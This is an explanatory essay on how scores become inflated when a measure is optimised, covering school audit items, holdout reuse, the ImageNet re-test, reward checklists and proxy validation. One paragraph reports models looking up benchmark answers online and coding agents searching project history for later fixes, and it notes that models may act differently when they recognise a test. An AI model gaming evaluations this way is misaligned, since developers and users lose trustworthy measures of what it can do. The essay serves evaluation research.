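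The scale depends on linking items, questions that examiners repeat each year to compare results. Suppose pupils get 60% of these right in the first year and 70% in the third, with 4 points of the rise real and 6 from coaching. The examiners assume that the questions are equally hard in both years, so they count all 10 points as improvement on the scale. In the third year they add audit items, on which the first year's pupils would also have scored 60%, and the third year's pupils score 64%. Because the examiners have already counted 10 points of improvement, they conclude that the audit items are harder than the linking items, and so mistake the 6 points of inflation for a difference in difficulty.

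To avoid this, examiners could give both kinds of question to pupils in another state, where nobody has coached for them. But that is expensive, the schools there have little reason to take part, and their pupils may not try hard on questions that look difficult. Alternatively, examiners could compare schools, since the gap between ordinary and audit items should be widest where there is most coaching. Koretz and Béguin cite an early analysis like this from Kentucky, which reused some of its questions. If schools had gained partly by preparing for the reused questions, new ones should have seemed relatively harder in the schools with the largest gains. The analysis found a modest effect of this kind in three of four comparisons in mathematics, but no relationship in reading.

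The three pilot trials used New York State's mathematics tests, whose scores were almost certainly inflated. The eighth-grade average had risen nearly seven times as much in three years as the state's NAEP average did over a four-year period that included those years, and state officials had publicly called the results misleading. Koretz and colleagues wanted to know whether audit items could detect inflation that everyone already accepted.

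In one trial, the researchers put six audit items into a separate tryout of new questions. The samples were small, and pupils had little reason to make an effort. In another, they used the real exam, which gave them large samples but allowed at most four audit items in each version. In the third, the state had lengthened its exam and begun to test some standards for the first time, so the researchers treated the questions on those standards as audit items. This gave them many pupils and more items, but they had not chosen the items.

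The audit items might have been harder than the others, so the average gap in scores meant little. The researchers looked instead at which pupils had the largest gaps. In many of the trials, these were pupils at poorer schools and pupils who had scored just below the "proficient" mark the year before, whom teachers have the most direct incentive to coach. Other trials found no such pattern. Since the scores were inflated, those results count against the audit rather than for the scores, although a test with so few audit items could easily miss a real effect. The method can also detect only differences in inflation, so it would find nothing if every teacher coached every pupil equally.

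Critics of the proposal suggested other approaches. Briggs (2010), in *Validate High Stakes Inferences by Designing Good Experiments, Not Audit Items*, preferred experiments. A state could, for example, give test-preparation materials to randomly chosen schools and see whether the gains carry over to a different test. AI developers can run such experiments more easily than a state can, by training two copies of a model that differ only in their reward. Sinharay, Haberman and Zwick (2010), in *Issues With Self-Monitoring Assessments*, discuss cheating and computerized adaptive testing, in which a program chooses each question based on the pupil's earlier answers. Such a test needs a large, varied pool of questions to stay secure. This variety also makes preparing for particular questions less useful, but teachers could still neglect whatever the pool leaves out.

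Koretz and Béguin also saw a political barrier. Everyone in a test-based system has an incentive to report large gains, and audit items can only leave those gains unchanged or reduce them. They concluded that self-monitoring would require a change of policy or a party with no stake in the results. AI developers who publish their own benchmark scores have a similar incentive.

### How reuse spoils a held-out set

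Teachers usually have to know something about an audit item to coach for it, but a held-out set of questions for models can become unreliable even if nobody sees the questions, because each score reveals some information about the set.

Suppose developers test 100 equally good models on the same 1,000 questions, and each model's true accuracy is 50%. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/1000}$, or about 1.6 points. If the models' errors are independent, the highest of the 100 scores will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the winner will look about 4 points better than it is. With 10,000 models, the exaggeration is only about 6 points. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, which makes the exaggeration smaller. If the chance errors in their scores correlate at 0.75, the best of 100 models will look only about 2 points better than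 it is.

Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, illustrates it with a cartoon about testing jelly beans of different colors for a link with acne. With 20 colors and no real link, there is a 64% chance that at least one color will appear significant at the usual 5% level.

The problem is worse when developers use earlier results to decide what to try next. Imagine that the questions have yes-or-no answers and that all 100 models are guessing. The developers reverse the answers of every model that scored below 50%, and then combine the 100 models by majority vote. Each model now has a slight advantage on these particular questions, and the vote adds the advantages together. With $k$ models and $n$ questions, the combined model's expected score is approximately

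$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100 models and 1,000 questions, this comes to 60%. On new questions the combined model would still get only 50%. The same 100 tests have produced an exaggeration of 10 points instead of 4.

*The Generic Holdout* gives the general rule that the number of questions a dataset can support grows exponentially with the dataset's size if analysts choose all the questions in advance, but only linearly if each question can depend on earlier answers.

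In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a remedy in which analysts use the training data freely but can reach the held-out data only through a program. If a model gets 72% on the training data, the program checks whether its result on the held-out data is close to that. If it is, the program confirms only that. If not, it returns the held-out result with carefully chosen random noise added. The analysts therefore learn very little about the held-out data unless they have overfitted, meaning that their model fits the training data better than new data.

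A counting argument from the same paper shows why restricting information helps. Suppose analysts have received 40 yes-or-no answers about a held-out set of 10,000 questions. There are $2^{40}$, or about a trillion, possible sequences of answers, so those answers could lead the analysts to at most about a trillion different models to test next. For any single model chosen without looking at the set, the chance that its score is wrong by 5 points or more is at most about $4 \times 10^{-22}$. Multiplying by a trillion to cover every model they might test still gives a chance of less than one in a billion.

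Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout program allows the number of queries to grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that the number of times the analysts overfit grows no faster than the square of that size. But the guarantee protects only against accidental features of particular questions. If all the checklists give longer answers higher scores, the program will correctly confirm that a long-winded model does as well on the held-out checklists as on the others.

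### A decade of image recognition

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image recognition models against the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years, and many expected that this reuse had badly distorted the benchmarks. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. For the best ImageNet models, the drop was equivalent to about five years of progress.

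The researchers divided the drop into three parts. If $A_S$ is a model's accuracy on the old test set, $A_{S'}$ its accuracy on the new one, and $A_D$ and $A_{D'}$ its accuracies on all the images that each procedure could have produced, then

$$A_S - A_{S'} = (A_S - A_D) + (A_D - A_{D'}) + (A_{D'} - A_{S'}).$$

The first part is the effect of tuning models to the old test images, the second is a difference in difficulty between the two procedures, and the third is chance. With 10,000 images in the new ImageNet set, chance could account for only about 1 point.

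A single model's results can't show whether accuracy fell because of tuning or because the new images were harder, so Recht and colleagues compared many models. Later models lost the least accuracy, though they had benefited from more years of tuning and should have lost the most if tuning were to blame. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the new images was approximately 1.69 times accuracy on the old ones, minus 72.7 points. An improvement from 90% to 95% on the old images therefore meant an improvement from about 79% to 88% on the new ones. The ranking of the models hardly changed. The new images were apparently a little harder. When the researchers kept only the easiest candidate images for ImageNet, accuracies almost exactly matched the original ones.

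So models can do much worse on a held-out set without any inflation. Comparing changes is usually more informative, such as checking whether the gap grows as training or tuning continues. The New York trials compared groups of pupils for the same reason.

The mild effect of reuse may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Image researchers adjusted their models by hand after seeing overall scores, whereas reinforcement learning uses the score of every attempt. A model also has much less to exploit in a correct label for a cat photo than in a checklist that rewards length. This study could not have revealed a flaw in the labeling procedure, because the new images went through the same kind of labeling as the old ones.

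### Stopping training and rewarding the measure

Developers can use an outside measure to decide when to stop training without making it part of the reward. This optimizes the model for the measure much less than rewarding it would. Choosing among 18 saved versions of a model conveys at most $\log_2 18$, or about 4.2, bits of information about the measure, whereas rewarding it in the checklist training of Gunjal and colleagues would produce about 320,000 scored attempts in a single pass through the questions. Choosing a saved version also can't teach the model a new way to exploit the measure, though it can favor a version that has already learned one in training.

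But a measure that developers use to decide when to stop training no longer counts as held out, and its result for the chosen version will be slightly too high. If 18 versions were equally good and each score had an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best would look about 1.8 points better than it was. Developers need another measure, one that played no part in the choice, to find out how good the chosen version is. And if they keep revising their checklists and retraining until the outside measure improves, they are gradually fitting the model to that measure by hand.

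Mahmoud and colleagues used HealthBench as an outside benchmark for the medical models in their checklist experiments, and the results show how much it can matter when training stops. With the weak training grader, the model's HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training grader's score was still rising, so developers who watched only that score would have kept training. With the strong grader, the HealthBench score kept improving up to the last saved version, where it reached 0.316.

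Mahmoud and colleagues also found a stopping signal that needs no outside grader. They put the checklist into the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated how probable the policy would find the same answers with and without the checklist:

$$\text{gap} = \text{average log-probability without the checklist} - \text{average log-probability with it}.$$

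The log-probabilities are averaged over tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time, and the gap is the average without the checklist minus the average with it. If the averages were −1.8 and −1.5, the gap would be −0.3. A gap close to zero means the policy answers much as it would if it could see the checklist.

In all four main training runs, this gap had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the score from the panel of three stronger models, and it peaked within 100 steps of that score. With the weak grader, the gap stopped improving midway through training, while the training grader's score kept rising almost to the end. Two larger policies showed the same pattern. The gap is useful because the panel needs three expensive model calls for every check, but the evidence comes from only one run for each setting.

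But the signal depends on the checklist, so it can't detect what the checklist leaves out. With the strong grader, both the signal and the HealthBench score favored training to the end, yet the panel, judging without a checklist, mostly preferred the original model's medical answers. HealthBench may have missed the decline because its checklists also mostly reward answers for including things. Stopping early can limit the damage from a flaw only if the stopping measure doesn't share it, since relying on a measure with the same flaw would lead to more training.

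### What a benchmark score can hide

Two models with about the same average score on familiar benchmarks can differ greatly on other tasks. For example, if a company tries both on tasks from its own work and its staff grade the results by hand, one model might average 15 points lower than the other.

This wouldn't prove that training had inflated the weaker model's benchmark scores. The benchmarks and the office tasks measure different mixtures of skills, and one model might be better at the skills the tasks require. For example, an employee who summarizes a long report has to decide which findings matter most, but a benchmark of short questions with known answers may barely test that skill. In the terms of the school research, that skill is an implicit element. Whatever its cause, the gap would be a good reason not to treat the benchmark average as a measure of useful work.

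A score based on a single try at each question can also hide unreliability. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering correctly each time will answer correctly five times in a row only 86% of the time. A person who relies on a model needs it to be right every time, so consistency is part of the construct. Testers can measure it by repeating each question and by asking close variants, which work like a parallel test form. The variants would catch a model that had memorized particular questions, but they could miss a weakness that affects all of them equally.

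Developers can keep test questions out of training and still get a misleading score if the model can find the answers during the test. NIST reports that Scale AI, an evaluation company, caught models looking up benchmark answers on the internet. When Scale AI blocked access to a website that hosted many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, users found agents searching the project's stored history for information about its later state. Even when a test is completely secure, a model that recognizes it as a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

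### Checks that use the same words as the score

An outside check can share a metric's errors because both depend on the same few words. In *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, Weon and Kang (2026) found an extreme case in a score meant to predict when two language models would disagree about refusing a request. The score measured how different the first 50 characters of the models' answers were. They explain that an easy way to check such a score is to look for typical refusal words, such as "cannot", in the same 50 characters.

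The AUC is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen case of disagreement above a randomly chosen case of agreement. A perfect score would have an AUC of 1, and a useless one 0.5. The score's AUC was 0.985 when measured against the keyword check, but only 0.592 when measured against a judgment based on the complete answers.

For example, when asked about the best way to steal a car, one model began by announcing its thinking process and the other by saying it could not help, but both eventually refused. The score treated the two openings as very different and the keyword check recorded a disagreement, so both measures wrongly indicated that the models had responded differently. Of the 13 pairs that the keyword check flagged, 11 were like this. The judgments about complete answers are also debatable, so Weon and Kang use this case only as an illustration.

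Their stronger evidence comes from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions with known answers. The check was whether the correct answer appeared in the text that the score used, and the researchers varied only the length of that text. At 50 characters, the score's AUC was 0.18 higher for the check than for actual correctness, which it predicted no better than chance. At 120 characters or more, the difference was at most 0.045. A researcher who relied on the check alone would have chosen the 50-character version because it agreed best with the check, even though it had not been shown to identify correct answers.

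Weon and Kang apply the check only to the rest of the answer, because the whole answer includes the part the score used, so checking all of it wouldn't solve the problem. Even this check isn't fully independent of the score. In the 50-character version, the score still predicted to some extent whether the correct answer would appear later in the text (AUC 0.634). It couldn't predict correctness, so the openings apparently predicted only the later wording.

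Weon and Kang examined 20 combinations of score and check, all from the same pair of models, and had enough evidence to reach a verdict on seven. They found no sign of the problem in five, reason for caution in one, and a clear failure only in the 50-character version of HotpotQA. Few published studies allow outsiders to repeat this kind of check. Weon and Kang tried 11 sets of outside results, and only three included what they needed.

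The same mistake would be easy to make with medical advice. Suppose a grader gives high marks to answers that begin with "Seek urgent care if". A check that searches the first paragraph for "urgent" will agree with the grader almost perfectly. A pharmacist who reads the whole answer and looks up the doses provides much better evidence of the answer's quality, even if the pharmacist agrees with the grader less often.

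### Forecasting human ratings before training

Developers can also use human ratings before training to estimate how much a metric will help. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, give a method for this. At least two people rate each of a few hundred answers, and the metric scores the same answers. If $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one, the gain in average human rating should be approximately

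$$A\sqrt{K} + BK, \qquad A = \sqrt{2}\,\rho\,\sigma,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the metric and the human ratings and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the human ratings. The coefficient $B$ captures how the relationship changes as optimization favors higher-scoring answers. If it is negative, the gain begins to level off. Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n sampling has the same form, but they fitted theirs to the results of optimization, while Choi and colleagues estimate $A$ and $B$ beforehand.

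For example, suppose the correlation is 0.5, human ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and $B$ is −0.3. Then $A$ is about 0.71. At $K = 0.1$, the first term predicts a gain of 0.22, and $B$ reduces this to 0.19.

Choi and colleagues estimated the coefficients from 30% of each set of rated items and tested their forecasts on the other 70%. Instead of training a model, they gave higher-scoring items more weight and calculated how much the average human rating rose. These are the results at $K = 0.1$:

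| Items and metric | Actual gain | Average error using $A$ alone | Average error using $A$ and $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, scored by one human rater | 0.215 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Summaries, scored by GPT-4o | 0.068 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| Translations, scored by one human rater | 0.852 | 0.130 | 0.085 |
| Stories, scored by one human rater | 0.333 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

The rating scales differ between rows. When a human rater supplied the metric, the other raters' scores served as the outside measure. On all four sets, a forecast based only on how consistent the ratings were did worse than one using $A$ and $B$, so consistency alone isn't enough to tell how well a metric tracks the ratings. On the summaries scored by GPT-4o, the consistency-only forecast had an average error of 0.151, more than twice the gain it was meant to predict.

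The method works only for very weak optimization. The researchers tested it up to $K = 0.1$, which for normally distributed scores means raising the average score by about 0.45 standard deviations. Choosing the higher-scoring of two answers usually exceeds that, with a $K$ of about 0.19. A heavy-tailed metric can also spoil the estimate of $B$. When the researchers gave 1% of the stories extremely high scores, the new estimates of $B$ were almost unrelated to the original ones.

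Choi and colleagues also trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on pairs of answers ranked by a reward model. A second reward model, kept out of training, stood in for human judgment. The gain, estimated on a fixed set of answers, was 0.021, about half of what the idealized reweighting would have achieved with the same $K$. The forecast's average error was 0.017, only slightly lower than the 0.021 from predicting no gain. The ratings can help developers decide whether a metric is worth trying, but even after this mild training, developers would have needed a held-out measure to find out how much the model had improved.
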